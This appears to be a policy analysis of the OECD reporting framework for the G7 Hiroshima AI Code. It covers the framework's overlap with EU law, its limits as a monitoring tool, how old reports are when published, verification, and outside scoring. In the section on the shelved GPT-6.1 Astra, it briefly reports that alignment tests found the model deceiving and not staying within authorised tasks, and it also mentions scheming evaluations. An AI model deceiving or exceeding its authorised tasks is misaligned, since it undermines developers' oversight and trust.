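The overlap is often loose, though. About a third of the questions address topics that the EU covers but don't even partially align with the EU regime, and another fifth address topics outside it. The question about usage statistics, which comes from the New Delhi commitments, is probably in the second group.

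The bigger gap in this view is that EU compliance work mostly makes the OECD report easier to complete, rather than the other way around. Salesforce and some of the Tokyo interviewees hope the report will reduce their work elsewhere, but the OECD states that taking part "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks". A company that has filed a report still has to meet every legal requirement separately, unless a government decides to accept the report as evidence.

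The OECD now describes the framework slightly more cautiously. On its page for the first version, it said that the framework "interoperates with similar initiatives", including risk management frameworks. On its 2026 page, it says only that the framework "aligns with" them.

Salesforce compares the framework to the security standard for payment cards, which let small businesses accept cards around the world without a large compliance staff. But card companies require merchants to follow that standard, and a merchant that doesn't can be fined or lose the right to take cards. A bank can therefore rely on the standard without investigating each shop. Filing an OECD report is voluntary, and companies don't have to prove what they write in it, so a regulator in Brussels has little reason to accept one in place of the paperwork it already requires.

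Common standards may be spreading through EU law rather than through the OECD framework. Hersey noticed that the first reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI, and called this a hint of a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules well beyond Europe. If that is right, EU law is causing much of the convergence in companies' practices, and the OECD's reports mainly record it.

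### Why monitoring is a higher standard

The G7 asked for a way to monitor how organisations apply the Code, which is hard to reconcile with judging the framework only by what companies learn. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* describes the framework as "a monitoring mechanism to facilitate the application" of the Code. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it again wrote that the framework contributes to monitoring.

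Mutual learning is a fairly easy standard to meet. If a hospital reads a bank's report and copies a good method for checking AI tools, the framework has achieved something, even if every other report is vague. Monitoring also has to detect companies that apply the Code badly or not at all. The framework is poorly suited to this because the OECD doesn't verify the substance of reports, and companies with weak practices can choose not to take part.

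One possible defence is that the G7 asked for only limited monitoring. The OECD describes its task as monitoring "voluntary adoption" of the Code, which could mean just counting the organisations that choose to implement it and summarising their answers. But the G7 also said in its Trento annex that monitoring should help it understand the Code's impact and effectiveness. For that, it needs evidence that companies behave differently because of the Code, or at least because they report on it.

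### Whether reporting has changed any company

Almost all the evidence that reporting changes companies comes from the companies' own accounts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Reporting Framework*, writes that participants reported "several internal benefits", and describes the framework as a way to build internal capacity and coordination. This is probably not independent support for the Tokyo interviews, because the ministry cites the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reporters, a group that included all 11 companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed. Ema and colleagues had also presented their findings at an OECD workshop three months before that analysis came out.

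Most of the interviewees had written the reports, so they had some reason to describe the work as worthwhile. They may well be right, since agreeing on terms and responsibilities is a plausible first step towards managing risk better. But neither the ministry nor Ema and colleagues name a company that delayed a release, added a safety test or changed its security because answering a question had revealed a gap.

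Bogen and colleagues are similarly positive about the internal benefits, which they think can include finding gaps and consolidating policies, but they don't give an example either. They also warn that companies and observers may come to see the reports as one more compliance task or public relations exercise. Changes in practice are hard to detect because, they found, most organisations didn't clearly separate practices they had adopted from those they were planning or piloting. A practice that first appears in a company's second report may therefore still be only a plan.

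Salesforce is one of the few companies to have written at length about taking part, and its posts offer little evidence of change. Its first post describes AI principles and an ethics advisory council from 2018 and generative AI guidelines from 2023, all of which existed before the framework opened. Its 2026 post, written after a full round of reporting, praises the framework warmly but doesn't mention anything Salesforce now does differently as a result.

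There is slightly better evidence that companies read each other's reports. Some of the Tokyo interviewees had done so and commented on how much the level of detail varied. Bogen and colleagues also found that organisations see the framework as a way to learn how others handle governance and risk. The OECD expects companies to learn from concrete examples in the reports. That seems reasonable, but no published account appears to show a company adopting a practice from another company's report.

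Comparing an organisation's two reports won't settle the matter either. Even if a practice in the second report really is new, it could have many causes, such as EU law, a demanding customer or a new product.

Bogen and colleagues suggest encouraging companies to explain how their governance has changed, whether because of the framework or for other reasons. The OECD could add one question asking what an organisation has changed since its last report and why. Companies would still be reporting on themselves, but their answers would be specific enough to challenge. For example, if a company claimed to have set up an incident team after its first report, its employees would know whether this was true.

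Reporting is least likely to change practices at the frontier developers, which already had safety staff and published policies. A change is more plausible at organisations like Malt or RATP, which may never have had to describe their AI risk practices in one place. France and Japan could test this fairly cheaply by interviewing their own companies before and after they report, and interviewing similar companies that don't report. They would need the comparison because companies that volunteer to report may already have been improving.

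## What the reports say about AI capabilities, and how quickly

The OECD promised policymakers insight into the inner workings of the AI industry. For a government whose country has no frontier AI developer, an obvious test of that promise is whether the reports show what frontier models can do.

Suppose an official in Ottawa has to advise ministers on whether AI will soon help amateurs attack a power grid. The official would want to know:

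- how the strongest models did in tests for dangerous capabilities;
- which of a company's own capability thresholds its models have reached;
- whether the company has stronger models that it hasn't released;
- how much AI is speeding up the company's own research;
- what the company expects its models to be able to do in a year or two.

The table compares these with version 2.0 of the questionnaire and with what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote in 2025. The last column covers all of Anthropic's first report but only OpenAI's answers on risk identification and testing. It doesn't cover the second round in 2026, when both companies may have volunteered more.

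| Information wanted | What version 2.0 asks | What the companies wrote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Whether public documents include a summary of results, and how the company shares results | References to system cards, but no scores |
| Thresholds reached | Whether the company has thresholds, and how it defines them | OpenAI explained its levels but didn't say which models had reached them; Anthropic linked to its policy |
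| Unreleased models | Nothing | Nothing about what they can do |
| Pace of AI-assisted research | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expected progress | Nothing | Nothing |

The form therefore has questions on two of the five topics, and both concern the company's procedures. Under question 15A, a company can tick "Summary of results from red-teaming and other testing" and paste a link, so the official learns that results exist and where to find them.

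Question 16A may help more, because it asks which outsiders receive evaluation results. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and the independent testers METR and Apollo. It referred readers to its o1 system card for Apollo's tests of scheming and METR's tests of autonomy and AI research. A Canadian official could use an answer like this to work out which foreign institute to contact.

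The gap on thresholds is more serious. OpenAI wrote that it records each model's capability level in a scorecard, but it didn't include any scores in that answer. A company whose best model is far from being able to help build a biological weapon could describe its thresholds in the same words as a company whose model recently passed them.

On the other three topics, a company would have to volunteer the information. It could do so in the OECD's optional comment boxes or in its answer to the question about other methods of transparency. The first version had a comment box at the end of each of its seven sections, and Anthropic left all seven empty. But elsewhere in its report, Anthropic mentioned the Frontier Model Forum agreement, which covers "capability advances", so developers have arranged to tell each other some of what the official wants to know.

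Both companies also publish some of this information elsewhere. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had used one of its regular risk reports to disclose an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, the unreleased model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

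OpenAI has published figures on its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter, which the company had tracked since January 2025, reached a record in August 2026. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an increase in available computing power, so it's hard to say how much of it came from AI.

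These figures are difficult to interpret, but they show that secrecy can't fully explain the gap in the OECD's reports. The companies were willing to publish something on unreleased models and the pace of research, but the questionnaire had no questions about either.

### How old the 2026 reports were on publication

The OECD's *Browse Reports* page lists 2 October 2026 as the publication date of all 31 reports in that batch, although organisations could submit from 28 May. The reporting period is listed as the second quarter of 2026 for 16 reports, including Anthropic's, and the third quarter for the other 15, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

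If the reporting period shows when an organisation submitted, Anthropic submitted its report by 30 June and waited between 94 and 127 days for publication. OpenAI could have waited between two days and three months, but it probably waited at least a month, because the OECD encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September.

The OECD doesn't define the reporting period, but the first round suggests that it does reflect the time of submission. For 24 of the 25 reports from 2025, it matches the quarter of the listed publication date. (The exception is NTT, whose report has a first-quarter label and an April date.)

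The publication dates are less reliable. The OECD's current site dates Anthropic's first report to 9:16 pm on 15 April 2025, the day of the deadline, and OpenAI's to nine minutes later. But an older copy of Anthropic's report is dated 22 April, and Bogen and colleagues write that the OECD published the first 19 reports at the beginning of May. The site's 2025 dates therefore seem to be when companies submitted their reports, while its 2026 dates seem to be when the OECD released a whole batch.

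Many organisations' reports were therefore probably delayed in 2026, seemingly by the decision to publish them in a batch. The four reports from November have three different dates, which suggests that the OECD can publish reports as they arrive. Even if the reporting period instead shows the months that a report describes, the information in Anthropic's report was at least three months old when it appeared.

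A report on Anthropic's policies can go out of date in three months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, about one every five weeks. The latest version that a report submitted by Anthropic in June could describe was that of 26 May. By the time the OECD published the report, a newer version had been in force for almost three months.

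The models change quickly too. Anthropic (2026) reports releasing Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, the day the OECD launched version 2.0, and it had announced Fable 5 by 10 June, at most 13 days later. A yearly report can't keep up with releases this close together, even if the OECD publishes it immediately.

The gap between rounds was longer still, with nearly 18 months between the listed dates of Anthropic's two reports. An official who checked the OECD's site in September 2026 would have found Anthropic's report from April 2025, which refers readers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic and the OECD follow the 2026 timetable again, the newest report on the site will be more than 15 months old when its replacement appears in October 2027.

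Anthropic published its own risk report much faster. The report covered events up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, 30 days later. Even so, thezvi wrote that a month "seems like quite a while" given how fast things now move.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Two events in the autumn of 2026 show the practical effect of these gaps. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The OECD published OpenAI's second report four days later. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

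So the news reached governments through the press. OpenAI's OECD report almost certainly came too early to include it. If OpenAI met the 1 September date, it submitted its answers at least 27 days before the story broke. It may have known some of the test results by then, but the OECD's rules would have kept unpublished findings out of the report if OpenAI considered them confidential.

OpenAI's decision to stop a release was no longer secret after 28 September, and it would have fitted well under question 2A, on how a company decides to deploy a model. Most companies can answer that question by describing a procedure, but a case in which the company stopped a release is much better evidence that the procedure works.

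An official who had read the news reports still wouldn't know how far short the model fell, whether OpenAI's staff kept using it internally, or what the company changed before it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An updated answer to 2A could have covered at least those changes without revealing anything dangerous.

OpenAI could have filed an update at any time but had not by the end of November. Its next report is not due until the autumn of 2027, when what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra will be mostly of historical interest.

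### Anthropic meets its threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the point at which AI substantially speeds up AI progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Information about how close Anthropic was to it came out in three steps:

| Date (2026) | Source | What it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's risk report | An unreleased model that did better than earlier ones on the test of substituting for researchers |
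| 5 November | METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data | An estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025 |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing for its share offering | A statement that it had met the threshold |

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic said in the filing that it based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

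This is close to the most important capability information a government could get. If models are improving twice as fast as before, a ministry that planned to have new safeguards ready in two years may need them in one. It also covers the pace of AI-assisted research and expected progress, two of the topics missing from the questionnaire.

Anthropic's second OECD report could not have included any of it, because the reporting period ended on 30 June, before even the August risk report. Like OpenAI, Anthropic could have filed an update in November, but it had not done so by the end of the month.

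Such an update could have included the conclusion but probably not the evidence. Anthropic had already told investors that it had met the threshold, so telling the OECD would have revealed nothing confidential. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up, and would have had to leave the same material out of an OECD report.

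An official who relied only on the OECD's site would have missed both events. Newspapers reported the shelved model within a day, but someone had to read a document written for investors before Anthropic's threshold could become news.

### Whether capabilities should be left to system cards

Defenders of the framework can argue that it was never meant to track AI capabilities. The OECD describes the questions as a guide to reporting on "practices and policies". Bogen and colleagues see the framework as an overview of an institution that complements documents about particular models. On this view, system cards cover capabilities, and an OECD report that repeated their test scores would be out of date within weeks.

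For released models, this reply is mostly right. A system card can explain a test in enough detail for readers to interpret the score. An official who wants to know how well Fable 5 can write malware would learn much more from its system card than from a yearly questionnaire.

But a system card normally accompanies a release, so a company that shelves a model or keeps its strongest one for internal use may never publish a card for it. The pace of research and the company's forecasts concern the whole organisation rather than a single model. The OECD asks its questions about the whole organisation too, so this information would fit better in its form than in a system card.

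Thresholds also blur the line between information about practices and information about capabilities. A company's policy may require strong security once a model can help with biological weapons. Unless readers know whether any of the company's models has reached that threshold, they can't tell whether the security should be in place today, so even the information about practices is incomplete.

Risk reports like Anthropic's can fill some of these gaps, but Anthropic's cover only one company, and few officials will read their 186 pages closely. The OECD could ask each frontier developer three short questions: which of its own thresholds its models have reached, whether it has a substantially more capable model that it hasn't released, and whether AI has changed the speed of its research. Companies could decline, but everyone would be able to see that they had.

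The first of these should be fairly easy to answer for released models, since the answer is often already in a system card. The second would meet the most resistance, because competitors would also want the information.

### Updating reports after major events

Timing would remain a problem even with better questions. Bogen and colleagues suggest that, instead of "rigid reporting cycles", the OECD could tie updates to major changes in a company's systems, such as a new deployment context, a significant jump in capability or a major incident.

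The idea is sound, but those triggers would probably have missed both events of autumn 2026. OpenAI's decision wasn't a deployment or, as far as anyone has reported, an incident, and OpenAI made it because of the model's behaviour, not a jump in capability. Anthropic based its statement largely on what it expected from future models. A company could argue that it needn't update its report for an expectation, because no system has changed.

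The triggers would work better if they depended on decisions that companies already make and record. A developer could update its report whenever it:

- concludes that it has met one of its own capability thresholds, or expects to;
- delays or withdraws a model for safety reasons;
- makes a substantial change to its frontier safety framework;
- has a major incident.

The first two would have covered Anthropic's statement and OpenAI's shelved model. They also avoid disputes over what counts as a "significant" jump, because the company has already made that judgement under its own policy. But a company could respond by writing vaguer thresholds or taking longer to conclude that it had met one.

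The OECD could try this without a new power, because it can already ask for "complementary submissions" between yearly reports. Staff could have sent requests to OpenAI on 29 September and to Anthropic on 11 November. They would only have needed to follow the news, which is much less work than checking whether reports are true.

The updates would have to be short, because frontier developers release models and revise policies so often. A few sentences would be enough to say what happened, which models it affects, and which answers in the last report no longer hold. The OECD would also have to publish the updates within days. If it held them for the next batch, as it seems to have done with the reports from June, an update could easily come out after the model it described had been replaced.

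Yearly reports should continue alongside the updates. Most of the 44 organisations that have reported are not frontier developers, and a company like Malt may go years without an event that merits an update. Without yearly reports, readers could not tell whether a company that published no updates for a year had experienced no major events or had stopped taking part.

Event-based updates would still mostly repeat information that had just become public, since companies can't put secrets in them. An official in Ottawa would gain a statement from the company itself, in a known place, within days of the news. That would help a small team that can't follow every filing and system card, but it wouldn't give Canada advance warning.

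## Whether the reports can be checked and compared

Even if companies updated their reports faster, they would still be describing themselves. The OECD checks the reports for completeness but not accuracy, so governments have to decide how far to rely on statements that nobody outside the company has verified.

For example, OpenAI wrote in its first report that an independent auditor reviews its security at least once a year. An official in Ottawa could use that sentence in several ways:

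- ask OpenAI for the auditor's latest findings, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary;
- write a yearly audit into a contract, so that OpenAI would owe the government one;
- ask other suppliers whether they do the same;
- keep the sentence in case a leak or a lawsuit later contradicts it.

But the official can't conclude from OpenAI's report that the company's security is good, or even that last year's audit took place, and would be unwise to skip any of the government's own checks because of it. OpenAI attested that the report was accurate to the best of its knowledge, but the most the OECD can do about a false statement is remove the company from a list.

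### What the first reports left out

Bogen and colleagues found that most answers in the first 24 reports were high-level and hard to verify, including many of the relatively detailed ones. Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave metrics, such as error rates or benchmark scores, that would help readers judge whether these were effective. The reviewers attributed this partly to the framework's design, which encouraged broad descriptions because the OECD built it to document and compare approaches, not to evaluate how well they work.

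Most organisations also did not separate practices already in use from those they were planning or piloting. A company that writes that it is "strengthening external testing" may have a team at work, be running a trial on one product, or have only requested a budget. Anyone counting the organisations that use outside testers could easily include all three. The OECD could largely fix this by asking when each practice began.

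Version 2.0 makes the distinction in only a few places. Organisations with AI agents can tick "Not currently implemented" when asked about controls. In the section on telling users that they are dealing with AI, organisations can optionally explain whether a mechanism is planned, in testing or limited to certain products. The question that covers red-teaming has neither option.

The reports also differ in scope. Bogen and colleagues classified 13 of the 24 as company-wide, 10 as a mix of company policy and material on specific models, and one as centred on a model. Some report writers told Ema and colleagues that they hadn't known which scope the OECD wanted.

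A company-wide answer is fine for staff training, but it works badly for testing. A developer might test its best model for months and a smaller one for an afternoon, then cover both in a sentence about "our models". In mixed reports, readers may assume that an example describes the company's general practice.

### Two answers about red-teaming

Question 1c in the first version was about red-teaming and similar tests. OpenAI answered in five paragraphs, and Anthropic in one sentence that refers readers to a section of its Transparency Hub. The table lists what a reader would need to compare the two companies' testing, and whether version 2.0 covers each item.

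| Needed for a comparison | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, April 2025 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | GPT-4o and o1, as examples | None named | Not requested |
| Amount of testing | More than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, with access for several months; no number of tests | Not given | Not requested |
| Results | Not given; links to system cards | Not given | A box for publishing a summary of results, and a link |
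| Outside reviewers | The American and British safety institutes, METR and Apollo | None named; the linked Hub named some | Boxes for independent red-teaming and for national institutes; names not requested |
| Effect on the decision to release | Not given in this answer | Not given | A description of the evidence and safeguards required |

OpenAI's answer is clearly more useful, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models better. Its most specific figure, the 100 testers, is for a model OpenAI had launched almost a year earlier. OpenAI gave the figure as an example and didn't say whether later models had as many testers.

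Even if companies reported the same kinds of figures, comparing them might not tell readers much. If Anthropic had reported 40 testers, readers still couldn't tell whether 40 specialists working for two months had done a better job than 100 people working for a week. Test results are also hard to compare, because a company whose testers found 300 problems may have a worse model than its competitor, or better testers. To compare the models, someone would have to run the same tests on both under the same conditions, which no questionnaire can do.

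A good answer could still be short. A developer could state who tested its most capable released model and for how long, what the testers tried to make it do, what they found, and what the company changed as a result. An official could then at least see whether two companies had looked for the same dangers.

### What the tick-boxes settle

The OECD says that version 2.0 makes reported practices easier to compare. In that version, readers can see whether a company claims a practice such as independent red-teaming and which companies left a box empty.

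A tick still gives very little information. Under question 2 of the OECD's form, organisations tick the practices they use, without saying how often or on which models. One round of outside testing on one model would justify the same tick as a permanent programme. The OECD makes this explicit in the question about published test results, where the boxes apply to documents for "any of your AI products".

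The form's definition of red-teaming adds to the problem. A footnote describes it as emulating an adversary's attack on an enterprise's "security posture". This is the older meaning from cybersecurity, and it doesn't clearly include asking a model for help with a biological weapon. A company that had only tested whether hackers could break into its servers could honestly tick the same box as one whose experts had spent months trying to get dangerous answers from its model.

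The word "independent" has no definition at all. A tester might depend on the developer for most of its income and still count.

A company's first and second reports are also hard to compare because the OECD changed some of the questions and, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications warns, how organisations answer them. If Anthropic ticked "independent third-party red teaming" in 2026, readers can't tell from its two reports whether such testing was new. Bogen and colleagues suggest keeping a stable core of questions and updating the rest separately. Questions about testing belong in that core because governments will want to follow the answers for years.

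### The dispute over ranking

At their June 2025 meeting in Tokyo, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for evaluating the reports, along with a sample ranking, to an audience that included many people who had written them. Some participants objected strongly. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it, so readers can't tell whether the objections came from officials, academics or the companies.

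Ema and colleagues agreed with those who objected to scoring the reports. They cite Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Companies would mention more types of testing if a score gave points for each type, and would stop describing incidents if it took points away for them. Microsoft discussed its security incidents in its first report, and a crude score could have ranked it below a company that wrote nothing about them.

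The researchers also worry that scoring could reduce participation, because reporting is voluntary and a company that dislikes its score can leave. They would prefer readers to credit companies for being transparent, and to consider a company's industry and culture when judging its report.

Bogen and colleagues, by contrast, think good practice earns little reward if readers can't recognise it. They think a framework like this can at first reward participants just for taking part, but becomes more valuable once readers can pick out the best performers. They also note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices, which is a reason to discount some of the objections in Tokyo.

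The objections are strongest against a single overall score, but most of the benefits that Bogen and colleagues describe need only a good way to compare specific answers. They recommend letting readers filter reports by type of organisation, size and question. Readers can currently browse the OECD's list by keyword, country and reporting period, so an official who wants to see how every model developer decides on a release has to open the reports one at a time.

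Comparisons of specific facts would also be harder to manipulate. If the OECD published a table showing which developers had named the outside testers of their latest model, a company could improve its entry only by naming testers, and those testers could object if the claim was false.

In any case, the OECD can't prevent rankings. The reports are public and anyone may grade them.

### What outside scoring shows

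Two attempts to score AI companies show how their reports might be checked and compared. The first, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025), uses a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023. The scores are based on what each company had publicly disclosed at the time. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Several of the companies have published much more since.

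The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and zeros for 11 companies. It's unlikely that 11 companies had no security for some of their most valuable property. They probably disclosed nothing that the rubric could count. A government that read the scores as a measure of security would be badly misled, but it would be right to conclude that it had no public evidence on the subject.

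The second attempt is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, although not every expert graded every area. One of the 10 indicators for information sharing is whether a company has reported under the Hiroshima process.

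| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Answered the institute's survey | Has reported to the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Yes | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes | Not eligible |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No | Not eligible |
| xAI | F | D | No | No |
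| DeepSeek | F | D- | No | Not eligible |
| Mistral AI | F | D- | No | No |

The Index covers six companies that have never reported to the OECD, including Meta and DeepSeek, so governments can use it to find information about them that isn't on the OECD's site. It leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and all the Japanese companies.

The institute's experts looked at everything Anthropic had published and gave it a B+ for information sharing, the highest grade in the table. But its first OECD report was the shortest of the frontier developers' and consisted mostly of links, so someone who graded only the OECD reports would probably have put Anthropic last among those developers. This supports the objectors in Tokyo, because a ranking of the reports would partly measure how much effort each company had put into the form.

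The survey column gives some evidence on whether scoring deters candour. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questions in 2026, even though no company had scored above a C+ in the previous edition. Meta answered after getting a D, but xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F. The five that answered also have the five highest overall scores, although Z.ai is only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. Better companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, since the institute counts it as an indicator and uses the answers as evidence. So scoring doesn't deter every company from answering, but it may deter the ones that governments know least about.

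The Index has the same basic weakness as the OECD's reports. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it doesn't assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

The Index's grades on current harms depend less on the companies' own statements, because the institute uses safety benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM Safety, which researchers can run on a model themselves. This is closer to verification, but it works only for models that outsiders can use, and it can't show who inside a company has the authority to stop a release.

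The grades also reflect judgements that a government might not share. The institute considers whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Each expert also decides how to weight the indicators. An official would do better to use the evidence behind the grades, which the institute publishes in long appendices, than to quote the grades.

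### Marking which parts have been audited

Bogen and colleagues propose that each report show whether an independent auditor has checked any part of it, and if so, who did the work, when, and what they found. OpenAI would have to add the auditor's name, the date and the main findings to its statement about its yearly security review. The official in Ottawa could then contact the auditor.

This would be worth doing even if the OECD still did not verify anything, because a false claim that a named firm carried out an audit in March would be easy to expose, while a vague claim of good security is almost impossible to disprove.

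Ema and colleagues think that audits might be better handled outside the framework. A company could still record an audit done under another scheme in its OECD report. Version 2.0 already has boxes that organisations tick if they use international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI. But readers can't tell from a ticked box whether an outside body has certified the company or the company only consults the standard occasionally.

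An audit mark would also have limits. Auditors often check whether a company follows its stated process. They might confirm that a senior manager signed off every release without knowing whether the tests would have caught a dangerous capability. Companies also usually choose and pay their auditors, and could have them check staff training but not the testing of frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's survey partly addresses this by requiring companies to state any financial or governance ties with their outside evaluators, and whether the evaluators depend on them commercially. The OECD could add that question to its framework.

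A firm with fewer than 10 employees, such as MGOIT, may not be able to afford an audit, so the mark should be optional. Readers shouldn't treat its absence as a bad sign in a small company, though they could reasonably do so for a frontier developer.

The best argument for the proposal is METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. Someone who read only the risk report couldn't have known this. If developers had to list outside reviews in their OECD reports, officials would see which statements a reviewer had examined and which the reviewer had disputed.

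## What governments have done with the reports and what else they can draw on

There is little public evidence that the reports have led governments to question suppliers or rewrite their own guidance, though even an unaudited report can be useful in these ways. Among the main policy documents of Japan, the G7 and the Friends Group, only a guide to writing more reports clearly uses what companies reported.

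### Endorsements and uses

One way to tell whether a government document uses the reports or only endorses the framework is to ask whether it would be different if no company had filed a report.

Staff at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications analysed the first-round answers to write the ministry's guide, so they have read the reports closely. The guide covers the framework and the questions, but not what the answers mean for Japanese policy.

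The G7 has endorsed the framework in its statements. Under Canada's presidency, the G7 (2025) recognised that the framework could support user trust through accountability and transparency. At a meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers commended the revised version as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making approaches to AI risk more coherent. They also wrote that governments need to understand advanced AI. All the first-round reports were available by then, but the ministers cited no findings from them.

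Japan's delegate, Noriko Horiuchi, wanted to use the revision to bring in more small and medium-sized firms, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). This aim, too, concerns getting more reports rather than using them. The ministers agreed to start separate talks, involving the OECD and members of an international network of AI testing bodies, on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, so they apparently don't think the questionnaire has solved that problem.

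Several governments have used the Code of Conduct, but that is not the same as using the reports. Japan's guidelines for AI businesses incorporate both the Code and the Hiroshima principles, according to an overview from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan first issued those guidelines in April 2024, ten months before the OECD opened the framework, so the first version could not have drawn on the reports. Canada's toolkit for small firms that deploy AI, which has its own section in the Japanese ministry's guide, builds on the Hiroshima process as a whole.

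The 2026 action plan of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which had 66 member countries and regions by March, includes no study of what the reports contain. Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt are the only governments leading projects. They plan workshops on applying the framework, seminars, and studies of how the Hiroshima process fits with other rules. Singapore and Japan, for example, are comparing the Code with a guide for Southeast Asian countries. Canada's government leads none of the projects, and South Korea's only entry comes from Fayston Preparatory School, which plans to compare the framework with the way schools are run and accredited.

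### Japan's law, plan and procurement rules

Japan's 2025 AI law leaves plenty of room for the reports to influence policy, because it contains few rules of its own. According to One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), a law firm network, the law has 28 articles, only one of which is effectively addressed to companies, and it sets no penalties. Guidelines fill in most of the detail.

The law also provides for government research and studies on AI. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the cabinet adopted on 14 July, the government promises to make this work more agile. It will also gather information on technological trends, incidents and evaluations at its AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs. The OECD reports would be an obvious source for this work. The plan's governance section includes a promise to develop and expand the Hiroshima process but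 doesn't mention the reports.

Procurement is another natural place to use them. *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline on buying and using generative AI that appears on the website of Japan's Digital Agency, refers to the Code as background. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who judges how risky a proposed use is by looking at three things:

- how much harm a wrong output could do;
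- who will use the system;
- whether an official checks the output before anyone relies on it.

If a project is likely to be high-risk, the officer reports it to an advisory board that includes Japan's AI Safety Institute. For cloud services that handle confidential information, officials normally choose from a government list of services that have passed a security assessment. The guideline's chapters on governance and risk don't direct them to the OECD reports. A report could still help with questions the list doesn't cover, such as how Microsoft reviews sensitive uses of its products.

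The framework has been open for almost two years, and its supporters don't appear to have pointed to a rule, contract or warning that a report prompted. The reports may still have had some influence. Officials don't cite everything they read, internal briefings are rarely public, and the second round of reports came out only in October. Canadian and South Korean ministries may have used the reports in domestic documents or decisions that the G7 and Friends Group texts don't mention.

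### Other ways to learn about frontier AI

Governments have several alternatives to the OECD's framework. In the table, an "outside government" is one with no legal authority over the developer and no part in the testing. The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Channel | Who must disclose | What | To whom | Does anyone check? | Can an outside government see it? |
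|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | No one; organisations volunteer | Practices across the organisation | The public | For completeness only | Yes |
| System cards and frontier safety frameworks | No one, unless a law such as SB 53 applies | Test results for a model; thresholds and safeguards | The public | Sometimes outside testers, usually by agreement with the developer | Yes |
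| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it; the AI Act also binds those that don't | Model documentation; for the most capable models, also risk assessments and serious incidents | Mainly the AI Office | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models | Only what the developer or the EU publishes |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and transparency reports; serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The public for the first two; the state's emergency services office for the others | No routine audit; the attorney general can sue over violations | Only the public documents |
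| Testing by national AI safety institutes | Usually no one; developers agree to give access | The model itself, sometimes before release | The institute | The institute runs its own tests | Only what the institute publishes or shares |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No one | A summary by experts of the evidence on capabilities and risks | The public | Experts review the evidence | Yes |

The most closely checked information tends to be the least widely available. For example, the EU's AI Office can question a developer about a risk assessment, but a Japanese official can't read the answer.

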